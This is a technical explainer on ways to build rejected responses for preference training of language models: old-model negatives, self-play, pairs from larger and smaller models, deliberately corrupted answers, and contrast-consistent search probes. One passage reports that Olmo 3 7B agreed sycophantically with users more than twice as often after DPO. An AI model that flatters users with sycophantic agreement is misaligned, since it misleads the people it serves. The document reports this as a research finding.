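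If the assumptions hold and $C$ stays bounded from round to round, the update must shrink to zero as the representations converge. The bound only limits how large the update can be, so responses with very different representations can still give a small update, or a large one in a useless direction. The theorem explains how pairs of similar responses could stall training, but it does not prove that less similar pairs will help.

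The gradient had not vanished in the paper's experiment either, since ordinary self-rewarding still raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 17.08% to 19.69% in the fourth round, when the gap was smallest.

### Negatives from the initial model

Temporal Self-Rewarding widens the gap from both sides. Each round uses 5,000 prompts:

1. The current model and the initial model each write seven responses to every prompt, and the current model scores all fourteen.
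2. The current model's highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one. The rejected one is the initial model's lowest-scoring response if that scores below the current model's worst. Otherwise it is the current model's worst.
3. The developer trains the current model on these pairs with DPO. The result is a temporary "future" model.
4. The future model writes seven more responses, and the current model scores them. If the best of these beats the chosen response, it replaces it. The rejected response stays the same.
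5. The developer goes back to the current model, trains it on the improved pairs and discards the future model.

Suppose that after some training the current model's seven responses to a prompt score between 4.0 and 4.8. Ordinary self-rewarding would pair the best with the worst, a gap of 0.8. If the initial model's worst response scores 2.0 and the future model's best scores 4.9, pairing those two instead widens the gap to 2.9.

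Each round of Wang and colleagues' method trains two models, so they compared two rounds of it with four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding. GPT-4o judged the AlpacaEval responses.

| Model | Win rate, ordinary | Win rate, temporal | Length-controlled, ordinary | Length-controlled, temporal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.42% | 8.20% | 3.37% | 3.41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.69% | 29.44% | 19.92% | 27.94% |
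| Llama-3.1-70B | 32.91% | 33.66% | 35.57% | 38.70% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.14% | 35.90% | 21.53% | 34.01% |
| Mistral-7B | 27.58% | 35.16% | 25.48% | 30.58% |

The gains are large for the three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The 3B model's gain nearly disappears after correcting for length, and the 70B model's gain is small on either measure.

Most of the improvement comes from the old negatives. Without the future model, Llama-3.1-8B reached a win rate of 29.06% after four rounds, compared with 29.44% with it, although its length-controlled rate was about two points lower. In the first round, the current model is still the initial model, so using old negatives amounts to choosing the worst of fourteen responses instead of seven. This made little difference (11.61% against 10.99%), but by the third round the win rate was ten points higher than with ordinary self-rewarding.

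The method still relies on the current model's scoring, because the initial model's response becomes the negative only if the current model gives it a lower score. If the current model scores short, correct answers too low, the initial model's short, correct answers will become negatives. The method also needs labelled data to start. The initial model was trained on 5,000 question-answer pairs from Open Assistant, where people had ranked the answers, and from the highly rated part of UltraFeedback. It was also trained on 1,871 grading examples, which the researchers kept only if GPT-4o's ranking matched the existing one.

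### The model's answer against a given answer

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) proposed self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*. SPIN uses no scores. It starts with prompts and good answers of the kind used for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers. In each round, the latest version of the model answers the prompts. For each prompt, the given answer becomes the chosen response and the model's answer becomes the rejected one. The loss has the same form as the DPO loss, with that latest version as the reference model and a constant $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$.

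One prompt asks how most commuters in Southampton travel. The reference answer notes a lack of current data and says that buses have historically been the most popular option. The model first answered that 55% of commuters drive, 23% use public transport, 12% cycle and 10% walk, figures that were probably invented. After one round of training, it described the available transport in general terms and gave no percentages.

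Chen and colleagues show that if a round of training reaches the exact minimum of the loss, the new model satisfies

$$p_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto p_t(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}{p_t(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

where $p_t$ is the model before the round and $p_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution of the given answers. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, and the model gives the first one 20% of the time while the dataset gives it 50% of the time. With $\lambda = 1$ the new model gives it 50% of the time, and with $\lambda = 2$ it moves only to 33%. With $\lambda = 0.5$ it overshoots to 80%.

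Once a model trained with SPIN matches the dataset, the chosen and rejected responses come from the same distribution, so the updates cancel on average and the model stops improving, however good or bad the dataset is. Until then, SPIN uses the model's answer as the rejected response even when that answer is better than the one in the dataset.

In experiments by Chen and colleagues, SPIN raised a 7B model's average score on six benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16 over four rounds, using 50,000 prompts. The model had already been trained on the same dataset, and further supervised fine-tuning on it added less than one point, so the negatives made a real difference. The dialogues in the dataset came from OpenAI's models, although Chen and colleagues describe the given answers as human data, so the experiment in effect contrasted a weaker model with a stronger one.

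SPIN did much worse in the comparison by Wang and colleagues. It raised their Llama-3.1-8B's win rate from 5.96% to 6.83%, although it was the only type of method they tested that used the given answers during these rounds. They suggest that fixed chosen responses limit how far the model can improve.

### A small model against a smaller one

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) removed both the given answers and the judge in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. For each prompt, one small model writes the chosen response and an even smaller model from the same family writes the rejected one. They hypothesize that a stronger model can learn from the difference between the two, even if it could already write a better response than either.

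The first test used something easy to count, the number of bold section headings in a response. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally wrote 5.9 headings. Supervised fine-tuning on responses with three headings reduced this to 4.4, because the model imitated them. But when DPO paired responses with three headings against responses with two, the model wrote 81.1 headings on average and made nearly every word a heading. Reversing the pairs reduced the number to 1.1. DPO had taught the model whether to write more or fewer headings, but not how many to write.

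They then trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that had finished supervised fine-tuning. The original recipe for the next stage of training, Tülu 3, takes responses from models with up to 72 billion parameters and has GPT-4o score them, at a cost of about $10,000. The simpler recipe kept the prompts and replaced everything else. Scores are averages over eleven benchmarks:

| Source of the pairs | Chosen model's own score | Tülu after training |
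|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3 data with GPT-4o scores | – | 63.0 |

Even training on responses from a model that scored 11 points lower than Tülu improved Tülu. On the best set of pairs, GPT-4o's labels matched 80.5% of the size-based labels. Training on GPT-4o's labels instead gave an average of 62.9.

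The recipe uses no labels for the new pairs, but all the models had already been trained on labelled data. The assumption that the larger model is better is also based on past results from benchmarks with known answers.

### Why two weak teachers can help a stronger student

Geng and colleagues prove a version of this for linear classifiers. The student and the two teachers are vectors $\theta_0$, $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$, and a classifier's accuracy depends only on the angle between its vector and the true one, $\theta^*$. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of these angles, so that a higher value means a more accurate classifier. If the student learns to prefer the labels of teacher $c$ over those of teacher $r$, the average update moves it in the direction $v = \theta_c - \theta_r$, with both teachers scaled to length 1. The student improves if

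$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\,\langle e_0, e_v \rangle$$

and training stops before it overfits to the teachers' errors. Here $e_0$ and $e_v$ are the parts of the student's vector (also scaled to length 1) and of $v$ that are perpendicular to $\theta^*$, which represent errors.

The left side is the useful signal, which depends on the gap between the teachers, not on how good either is. The right side is large when the difference between the teachers' errors points in the same direction as the student's errors. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, the left side is about 0.096, so training helps if $\langle e_0, e_v \rangle$ is below about 0.12.

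In a space with many dimensions, random directions are almost perpendicular, so this usually holds. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of randomly drawn teacher pairs with these accuracies would improve the student. But language models learn from overlapping text, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. The proof shows that the effect is possible without strong teachers, but a developer can't use it to determine whether a particular pair of models will work.

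### Use in later models

*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open language models, combines pairs of this kind with pairs that a GPT model judged, and finds that the two types improve different skills. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the training set had 125,000 pairs of each type, plus 10,000 multi-turn pairs. For the pairs based on model size, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen responses and Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected ones.

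The approach can also work for long reasoning. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) compared two sets of preference pairs. The first preferred a 7B reasoning model's responses to those of a 3B one, and the second paired DeepSeek-R1 solutions, using a program to check which was correct. DPO on either set improved the original model's reasoning by a similar amount. This suggests that a difference in model size can sometimes replace an answer key, even when the responses are much weaker than DeepSeek-R1's.

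### Easy prompts and shared errors

The smaller model is often right. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, Qwen 2.5 3B answers 77.7% of questions correctly and the 1.5B model answers 66.2%. On training questions of similar difficulty, about two thirds of the rejected responses would therefore contain the right answer. If the two models made their errors independently, the pairs would divide as follows:

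| Larger model | Smaller model | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 51% |
| Right | Wrong | 26% |
| Wrong | Right | 15% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8% |

Correctly ordered pairs outnumber reversed ones, which may explain why Tülu's accuracy on GSM8K still rose from 76.0% to 83.4% with this pair of models. But in more than half of the pairs the final answer makes no difference, so DPO can learn only from other differences, such as layout or how clear the working is.

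*From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (Sun, Zhang et al., 2026) used known answers to check how often the larger model's answer deserved to be the chosen one, across seven pairs of models. Only 17.6% to 23.6% of response pairs contained one right and one wrong answer. Within those, the larger model was right 84.5% to 89.1% of the time on search tasks, but only 66.3% to 66.8% on mathematics. So in about 7% of all mathematics pairs, the chosen answer was wrong and the rejected one was right. Training on data from each of the seven model pairs still improved the student, Qwen3-8B, which suggests that DPO can tolerate many reversed labels if the remaining signal is consistent.

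In most pairs, both answers were wrong. The larger model's attempt may still be closer to a solution, but the final answers cannot show this. If both models make the same mistake, training on the pair cannot teach the student to avoid it, because the chosen response contains it too. In the linear proof, such shared errors cancel out of $v$, so they do no direct harm, but a student that already makes them will keep making them.

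Developers can check without labels whether the two models give the same final answer, and drop the prompts where they do. This removes pairs in which both models are right or both make the same mistake. It also removes any pairs whose explanations differ usefully, and it keeps pairs in which the older or weaker model gave the better answer.

### When the difference is not quality

Even a correctly ordered pair can make a model worse if both responses are too good. Geng and colleagues trained Tülu on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models. Scores generally rose with the gap in quality until it reached about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. But pairing the 72B model with the 32B or 14B one made Tülu worse than before training. During DPO, the probabilities of both responses fell. Geng and colleagues suggest that training had made good behaviour less likely, because even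 the rejected responses were much better than what Tülu could write.

A smaller model can also differ from a larger one in ways that have nothing to do with quality. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how well a single feature of style, such as the use of headings, predicts which response is the chosen one. If the larger model shows the feature in a fraction $p_c$ of its responses and the smaller one in a fraction $p_r$, the accuracy is

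$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If the larger model uses headings in 80% of responses and the smaller one in 30%, headings alone identify the chosen response 75% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models does not reduce that percentage. DPO can then lower its loss by training the policy to use headings, as it did in the experiment with bold text.

In their data, Qwen3-4B wrote the longer response in 81.66% of pairs with Qwen3-0.6B. Two OLMo 2 models produced no such difference in length. But on GSM8K questions, a simple classifier using only formatting could separate chosen from rejected responses well for one pair of OLMo 2 models and one other pair, and perfectly for one of the two.

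Curci and colleagues also got much worse results than Geng and colleagues. They regenerated the responses in an existing preference dataset, using a single pair of models for each version, and trained OLMo2-1B-SFT on each version. The original data, in which many models wrote the responses and a language model judged them, raised the average score by 4.80 points. The single-pair versions lowered it by 0.14 points on average.

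The problem Tülu had with the 72B model may partly explain this. Some of the single pairs took their rejected responses from Gemma 2 9B, which is far stronger than a 1B student. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-4B over Qwen3-0.6B also gave poor results with several larger students. The role of style is also uncertain, since nobody removed the style differences and trained again. Curci and colleagues instead took responses from nine models, which they ranked by benchmark scores. Three of four students did better with this method than with single pairs. Gemma 2 2B, for example, gained 2.00 points instead of 0.82. The judged data still gave better results.

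Habits other than formatting can pass to the student in the same way. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that Olmo 3 7B agreed sycophantically with users more than twice as often after DPO as before. Training only on the size-based pairs produced more sycophantic agreement than training only on the GPT-judged pairs.

Model size is also not a good guide when the two models were trained differently. Sun and colleagues used a 7B model as the stronger source and a 3B model as the weaker one, both from ZeroSearch, a method that trains search agents on simulated search results. This pairing lowered Qwen3-8B's score on a set of multi-step questions by 1.3 points. They suspect that the two models had learned different things because their simulations differed in difficulty.

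### Negatives the current model would not write

Negatives from an old or weak model can be out of date from the start. If the initial model often stopped mid-sentence and the current one never does, a response that stops mid-sentence will get a low score and produce a wide gap, but it isn't an example of the mistakes the current model still makes. Lowering the probability of text that is already unlikely can also have side effects, which depend on the loss.

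SPIN largely avoids this problem by sampling new negatives in every round. Temporal Self-Rewarding becomes more prone to it as training continues, because the initial model's worst response is increasingly likely to score below anything the current model writes. The size-based pairs are prone to it from the start because the student wrote neither response.

The good results with these methods show that such negatives can still be useful, but they don't show how much better fresh negatives with the same gap in quality would be. A developer can at least measure the problem by comparing the average log-probability per token that the current policy gives to each negative with the average it gives to its own samples. This requires no labels or new text, and repeating it each round would show when the negatives have gone out of date.

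## Writing a worse answer on purpose

A developer can introduce a mistake deliberately instead of waiting for a weak model to make one. She changes the question, the instructions or a good answer in a way that should make the response worse. The change determines which response is labeled worse, so nobody has to compare the two. This works only if the change does make the response worse, and if the model learns to avoid the mistake itself rather than a side effect of how it was introduced.

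### Answering a slightly different question

Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, used this method to train a judge:

1. A language model answers the original question. Its answer becomes the better response.
2. The same model writes a modified question that is closely related to the original but differs in meaning.
3. It writes a good answer to the modified question. This becomes the worse response to the original one.
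4. The judge compares the two responses 15 times and explains its verdict each time. The developer keeps one explanation that supports the constructed label, and drops the pair if there is none.
5. The developer trains the judge on these explanations and repeats the last two steps with the improved judge.

Suppose the original question is "A train covers 180 km in 2 hours. What is its average speed?" The better response is 90 km/h. The modified question might be "How long does a train take to cover 180 km at 90 km/h?" The answer to the modified question, 2 hours, is correct and well written, but it does not answer the original question.

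Wang and colleagues built pairs from 20,582 reasoning questions that people had asked a chatbot. The accuracy of Llama-3-70B-Instruct on RewardBench rose from 75.4% to 83.9% after one round of training on these pairs and to 88.3% after five. Training on about 10,000 human annotations instead gave 85.6% after one round and at most 87.0% after further rounds. The new pairs needed no human preferences, but the starting model had already been trained on human preferences.

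Modifying the question first seems worthwhile. When Wang and colleagues instead asked a model for a bad answer to the original question, one round of training gave 80.7%, compared with 83.8% for the modified questions.

The gains were uneven, however. Accuracy on difficult chat comparisons rose from 58.9% to 84.2%. Accuracy on reasoning rose only from 78.5% to 81.0%, even though all the training questions involved reasoning, while the judge trained on human annotations reached 86.7% after one round. This may be because these negatives mainly teach a judge to check whether a response addresses the question. A response with a wrong calculation usually does, so it would pass this check.

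### Asking for a good answer and a bad one

*RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) has one model answer each prompt twice, under opposed instructions. The two versions of the prompt differ only in a short phrase, such as a request for a "harmless" or a "harmful" response. The response to the harmful version becomes the negative example, without any scoring.

For example, a user might write, "My neighbour plays loud music every night. What should I do?" The model suggests talking to the neighbour when given the harmless instruction, and cutting the cable to his speakers when given the harmful one. The developer then removes the instructions and pairs both responses with the user's original message.

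Yang and colleagues used about 40,000 prompts for each of three tasks: harmlessness, helpfulness and writing story outlines. They trained a preference model on the pairs, then used its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. The method uses no human preference labels, although people wrote the contrasting phrases. The comparison method sampled two ordinary responses and had the model score them. With LLaMA-7B producing the data, GPT-4 rated the outputs of the model trained with opposed instructions better in 84.8% of comparisons on harmlessness and 85.4% on helpfulness. With LLaMA-30B producing the data, the figures were 60.3% and 47.8%.

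A further experiment kept the same pairs but replaced their labels with the model's own scores. With data from the 7B model, GPT-4 preferred the results of training on the original labels in 86.0% of harmlessness comparisons. With data from the 30B model, that figure fell to 54.6%, and on story outlines GPT-4 preferred the results of training on the new labels 63.6% of the time. Labels that come from the instruction are therefore most useful when the model's own scores are unreliable. These are base models from 2023, and the advantage is probably smaller for current models.

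Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Just Say What You Want*, replaced the opposing words with scores. They prompt the policy for an answer worth 10 out of 10 to get the chosen response, and for one worth a lower score to get the rejected response. They wanted to avoid self-grading because Mistral-7B had given about 80% of its own responses the same grade, 4 out of 5.

The requested score for the rejected response started at 3 and rose over three rounds, so that the negatives became harder. Mistral-7B's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 21.5% to 25.9%, compared with 23.7% when the requested score stayed at 3. Self-grading lowered the win rate from 21.5% to 19.7%. The method still depends on seed data, because the model had already trained on the preference pairs in UltraFeedback, a dataset of 64,000 prompts whose responses GPT-4 had scored.

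Xu and colleagues support the method with a simple model of what a requested score does. If $f(x,y)$ is the true quality of response $y$ and $r$ is the requested score, they assume that the policy follows a distribution of the form

$$\pi(y \mid x, r) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(-\gamma\,[f(x,y) - r]^2\big)$$

where a larger $\gamma$ means that the policy keeps closer to the requested score. Suppose a prompt has three equally likely responses, with true qualities of 3, 5 and 9, and $\gamma = 0.1$. The policy then writes them with these probabilities:

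| Requested score | Quality 3 | Quality 5 | Quality 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59% | 39% | 2% |
| 7 | 13% | 43% | 43% |
| 10 | 1% | 8% | 91% |

When the developer raises the score for the rejected response from 3 to 7, the best response becomes the negative 43% of the time instead of 2%. Making negatives harder therefore produces more false negatives. The formula also assumes that the policy's interpretation of a score matches true quality, which a developer would want to check. Xu and colleagues found that an outside reward model gave higher average scores to responses written for higher requested scores, but an average does not show how many individual pairs were in the wrong order.

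In *Negative Self-Distillation* (2026), the policy reads its own first solution to a problem and then writes an instruction designed to cause flawed reasoning. This step does not use a known answer.

### Editing errors into a good answer

The most controlled method is to start from a good answer and change part of it. In the train example, an editor could change "180 ÷ 2 = 90 km/h" to "180 ÷ 2 = 80 km/h" and leave everything else alone.

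*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta made worse answers to train the version of Llama 3 that answers questions about images. Meta used a language model to introduce subtle errors into conversations from the supervised fine-tuning data, such as a different object, a different attribute or a mistake in a calculation. It then paired each edited response, as the rejected one, with the original as the chosen one. For the reward model, Meta also changed words and numbers that referred to the image, so that the model would have to look at the image to tell the responses apart. Human evaluators preferred the model after DPO, but Meta had combined the edited pairs with human comparisons and samples from its own models, so this does not show how much the edited pairs contributed.

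Rao, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *SeaPO*, measured the effect of such edits separately. They had each model edit good answers from UltraFeedback to introduce one of three kinds of error: a wrong fact or calculation, a flaw in logic, or an invented detail (a hallucination). They then trained the same model with KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from single responses marked as good or bad. The results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct include MATH, a set of competition problems, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods:

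| Negatives | MATH | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | Average of seven scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 47.2 | 72.5 | 42.4 | 64.3 |
| UltraFeedback's own rejected responses | 46.8 | 73.4 | 51.0 | 65.7 |
| Edited, with no particular kind of error | 56.6 | 70.8 | 55.6 | 68.5 |
| Edited, invented details only | 53.7 | 74.4 | 60.8 | 69.9 |
| Edited, equal mix of the three kinds | 56.5 | 75.4 | 60.2 | 70.2 |

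Edits that didn't target a particular kind of error gained 4.2 of the 5.9 points, so most of the improvement came from editing itself. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gained 3.6 points on average, mostly from TruthfulQA, but its scores on MATH, GSM8K and a set of reasoning tasks all fell.

The number of errors mattered too. Training with negatives that had many errors gave an average score of 68.5, compared with 66.4 for those with few errors and 64.4 for those that were almost entirely wrong, which was about the same as no training. Xiao and colleagues similarly found that the worst of the sampled responses was a poor choice of negative.

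These pairs still depend on labels, because GPT-4's scores determined which answers were good enough to edit. Any editing method has this limit, because it can show that the edited answer is worse than the original but not that the original was right.

### Corrupting steps in reasoning and search

More recent methods often corrupt the steps that lead to an answer. In *Long Listening Thoughts*, Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this for a 7B model that answers questions about sound recordings. They gave an 80B language model the question, a correct chain of reasoning, the correct answer and a detailed text description of the recording. It then wrote a plausible but wrong chain of reasoning in which it misheard or misread some detail. They told it to match the length and format of the correct one.

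They also had a reasoning model continue many of the wrong chains, notice the mistake and reach the right answer. This gave them 60,000 preference pairs, with 20,000 of each of the following kinds:

- a correct chain over a wrong one;
- a correct chain with further checking over a wrong one;
- a wrong chain followed by its correction over the same wrong chain without the correction.

DPO on these pairs raised accuracy on three audio benchmarks, from 76.3% to 78.2%, from 62.2% to 63.7%, and from 65.0% to 66.0%. When the trained model stopped to recheck its reasoning, 8.7% of its answers changed from wrong to right and 4.9% from right to wrong.

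Written errors might be less useful than real ones. *Forward versus Backward* (2026) raises this concern about simple synthetic negatives, and instead uses sampled solutions whose answers are known to be wrong. Kim and colleagues compared the two sources by replacing the written errors with the 7B model's own. After DPO, the results were 77.9%, 63.7% and 65.8%, almost the same as with the written errors, although both sources relied on known answers.

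*LiteSearch-VL* (Khaki, Safaei and Ginotra, 2026) applied the idea to small models that search the web to answer questions about images. It started from about 133,000 decisions in successful searches by a stronger system. GPT-5 wrote five kinds of bad alternatives to these decisions: answering too early, choosing the wrong tool, writing a weak query, repeating an earlier query or ignoring the image. This produced 324,121 pairs, of which about 234,000 were short enough for training.

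Despite all this data, average accuracy rose by only 1.0 point for the 2B model and 1.7 points for the 4B model, and the confidence intervals before and after training overlapped. Imitating the stronger system's searches had a much larger effect, at least on the 2B model, which could hardly produce an answer beforehand. Khaki and colleagues suggest building pairs from the small models' own searches next.

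An edit can also deliberately keep the final answer correct. *From Proof to Program* (2025) addresses solutions that rely on code output instead of giving an argument. It uses GPT-4.1 to rewrite passages of good solutions so that they skip steps or rely on the code's output. It keeps only pairs in which both versions reach the correct answer, so DPO has to learn from differences in the reasoning.

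### When the change does not make the answer worse

A modified question can have the same answer as the original. If the modified question in the train example were "A train covers 270 km in 3 hours. What is its average speed?", the answer would still be 90 km/h. An edit can also leave the meaning unchanged, for example by changing "2 hours" to "120 minutes". Opposed instructions fail when the model ignores them. A model with strong safety training might refuse to write the harmful response, leaving both responses in the pair harmless.

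In one of the few measurements, Rao and colleagues had two large models check whether edited answers contained the requested kind of error. Qwen2.5-72B found it in 43,577 to 47,069 answers, depending on the kind, and Llama-3.1-70B in 38,894 to 46,995. Rao and colleagues do not state how many answers the models checked. If there was one for each of UltraFeedback's 64,000 prompts, the models did not find the requested error in roughly 26% to 39% of them. Not all of these would be false negatives, since an answer could contain a different kind of error and the checking models make mistakes.

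Khaki and colleagues initially found problems in 54% of the GPT-5 negatives they audited. They then changed the prompt to require GPT-5 to write as if it were the small model making the mistake and to refer only to images that existed. The rate fell to 0% on the same fixed sample, but it could be higher on other records. A program also rejected negatives that contained the correct answer, a check that requires an answer key. About 28% of the original decisions produced no acceptable negative. None of the program's checks could establish that a supposedly weak query would find worse results.

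How convincing an error is also depends on the model that writes it. When Rao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B using answers edited by a 1.5B model, it scored 44.8 on TruthfulQA, compared with 60.2 when it edited its own answers. A 72B editor did no better than the 7B model on this test, so the 7B model was apparently good enough.

A further check by a judge can remove some failures. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) adds the model's own scores to pairs from opposed instructions, because the instructions do not guarantee that the intended response is better. But a check can be too weak to help. In the *Self-Taught Evaluators* procedure, the judge has to agree with the constructed label only once in 15 attempts. If the responses are equally good and the judge picks at random, the check rejects only about one in 33,000 pairs.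 Even if the intended negative is clearly the better response and the judge prefers it 90% of the time, there is a 79% chance that at least one of 15 independent attempts supports the wrong label, and the judge would then train on an argument for that label.

### Learning the mark instead of the error

Even when a corruption successfully makes an answer worse, the policy may learn a surface feature the corruption introduced instead of the intended difference, as with the headings in pairs from a larger and a smaller model. If an editor adds false statements to good answers and also tends to shorten them, training can make the policy write longer responses without making it more truthful.

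Some of these marks are easy to see. Rao and colleagues noticed that answers with invented details were often much shorter than the originals. When Xu and colleagues requested a perfect score, some responses began with an announcement of a 10-score answer, so they used text patterns to remove such responses. Khaki and colleagues used a program to reject any negative whose reasoning mentioned that the mistake was intentional.

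An error can also be too easy to recognise. *Strengthening Multimodal Large Language Model with Bootstrapped Preference Optimization* (2024) gives a language model several examples of how to falsify answers about images. One falsified answer describes a woman running towards a car and then says there are no cars on the street. The answer contradicts itself, so a model can reject it without looking at the image. A better example changes the colour of a black apple to yellow. Yellow is the more likely colour for an apple, so only the image shows that the answer is wrong.

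Tone may have had a similar effect in the work on opposed instructions. In one conversation, a user wants to spread a damaging claim about someone, and the response to the harmful instruction cheerfully encourages him but gives no practical help. Many harmful responses are calm and practical, and a preference model that had learned to penalise malicious cheerfulness would miss them. Yang and colleagues' 7B preference model agreed with human labels on harmlessness only 52.4% of the time. Such a shortcut could explain this result, but so could noisy pairs or errors in the human labels.

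Developers can reduce the problem by making the two responses as similar as possible in everything except the error. Yang and colleagues recommend wording the opposed instructions almost identically, and say this often matters more than making them strongly opposed. They argue for this rule but did not test it separately. Matching the responses' length and format, as Kim and colleagues did, removes two of the most obvious differences.

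If an editor's wording is the problem, the developer can have the same model also rewrite the good answer, without changing its meaning, so that both responses share the editor's style. This doubles the number of rewrites, and some will introduce errors into the chosen response. *Self-Taught Evaluators* gets a similar benefit with less compute, because one model writes both responses and tries to write a good answer each time.

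In the pairs where a correction follows a wrong chain of reasoning, both responses begin with the same text. Any mark in that text occurs in both, and the text's probability cancels out of the DPO loss. Training therefore compares only what comes next, which either corrects the mistake or stops with the wrong answer. When Kim and colleagues replaced these pairs with more of the other two kinds, accuracy fell by about 1.5 points on two of the three benchmarks and hardly changed on the third. However, the corrected response is always longer, so the model could still learn to prefer length rather than correction.

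Mixing several kinds of corruption helps if they change the surface features of an answer in different ways. If some edits shorten an answer and others lengthen it, length predicts the label less well. In Rao and colleagues' results, the equal mix scored only 0.3 points higher than invented details alone, and the gain could also have come from covering more kinds of error. Before training, a developer can test whether a simple classifier can identify the negatives from surface features alone.

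The smallest possible edit leaves the fewest signs of editing, but it can give DPO too little to learn from. *Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists* (2025) describes pairs of tool calls (structured requests to other software) that differ in only a few tokens. DPO produced only weak updates on these pairs, and the correct calls lost probability along with the wrong ones.

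## Using negated statements

A developer can turn any clear statement into a contradictory pair by adding or removing a "not". "Cats are mammals" and "Cats are not mammals" cannot both be true, so she can be sure that one is false without knowing anything about cats. Editing an error into an answer, by contrast, gives a reliable negative only if the original answer was right. Negated pairs also take almost no effort to make, and the two statements have nearly the same length, topic and style.

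A statement and its negation cannot both be true or both be false, but the pair has no label showing which is false. To find the false statement, one method searches the model's internal activity for a signal that satisfies this constraint. Others start from a sentence they assume is true and use its negation as an ordinary negative example.

### Contrast-Consistent Search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS). It reads yes/no answers from a model's activations, the numbers that the model computes while it processes a text. The model itself does not change. CCS trains only a probe, a small classifier that takes the activations as its input:

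1. For each question, the developer writes a contrast pair: $x^+$ is the question answered "Yes", and $x^-$ is the same question answered "No".
2. The model reads both texts, and the developer records its activations at the last token of each.
3. She normalises the two halves separately. From each "Yes" activation she subtracts the average of all the "Yes" activations, and she does the same for "No".
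4. The probe turns each normalised activation $\tilde\phi(x)$ into a probability that the text is true, $p(x) = \sigma(\theta^T\tilde\phi(x) + b)$. Training adjusts $\theta$ and $b$ so that the two probabilities in each pair fit together.
5. To answer a question, she averages $p(x^+)$ and $1 - p(x^-)$ and checks whether the result is above 0.5.

The normalisation matters because the most obvious difference between the two texts is their last word. Without normalisation, a probe could give a probability of 1 to every text that ends in "Yes" and 0 to every text that ends in "No". This would satisfy the constraint perfectly while answering "Yes" to every question. With pairs of statements, a probe could use the word "not" in the same way.

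Suppose one activation rises by 5 when a text ends in "Yes" and falls by 5 when it ends in "No". It also rises by 1 when the text is true and falls by 1 when it is false.

| Text | Before normalising | After normalising |
|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? Yes | 6 | 1 |
| Are cats mammals? No | −6 | −1 |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? Yes | 4 | −1 |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? No | −4 | 1 |

The averages are 5 for "Yes" and −5 for "No". When the developer subtracts each average from the values for that answer, only the effect of truth remains. This works only because the two questions have different correct answers. If "Yes" were correct for both, the averages would be 6 and −6, and subtracting them would remove the effect of truth too. Burns and colleagues balanced the correct answers in their datasets, which requires knowing them.

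Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues later tested how much the balance matters, using Llama 3.1 models without post-training. On school mathematics problems, several label-free methods did as well with almost no correct solutions in the training data as with equal numbers of correct and incorrect ones. When the task was to tell safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones, the methods did poorly even with balanced data and often did worse with unbalanced data.

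### The loss for one pair

Writing $p^+$ and $p^-$ for the two probabilities, the CCS loss for a pair is

$$L_{\text{CCS}} = \big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term measures consistency, because the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1. The second term rewards confidence, because it is small when at least one of the two probabilities is close to 0.

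| $p^+$ | $p^-$ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |

With the consistency term alone, a probe could reach zero loss by outputting 0.5 for every text. The confidence term alone would also fail, because a probe could minimize it by labeling every text false. The pair (0.9, 0.8) has the highest loss because the probe rates both a statement and its negation as likely to be true.

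The loss has a small flaw. It is 0.20 for (0.4, 0.4), lower than for (0.5, 0.5), even though 0.4 and 0.4 do not add up to 1. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) describe this as an unjustified downward bias and use a symmetrical version of the loss.

A more serious limitation is that swapping the two probabilities in every pair, for example from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9), reverses every answer but leaves the loss unchanged. CCS can therefore sort statements into two groups, but it doesn't determine which group is true. Burns and colleagues tried both options on the test set and reported the more accurate one, a choice that requires labels.

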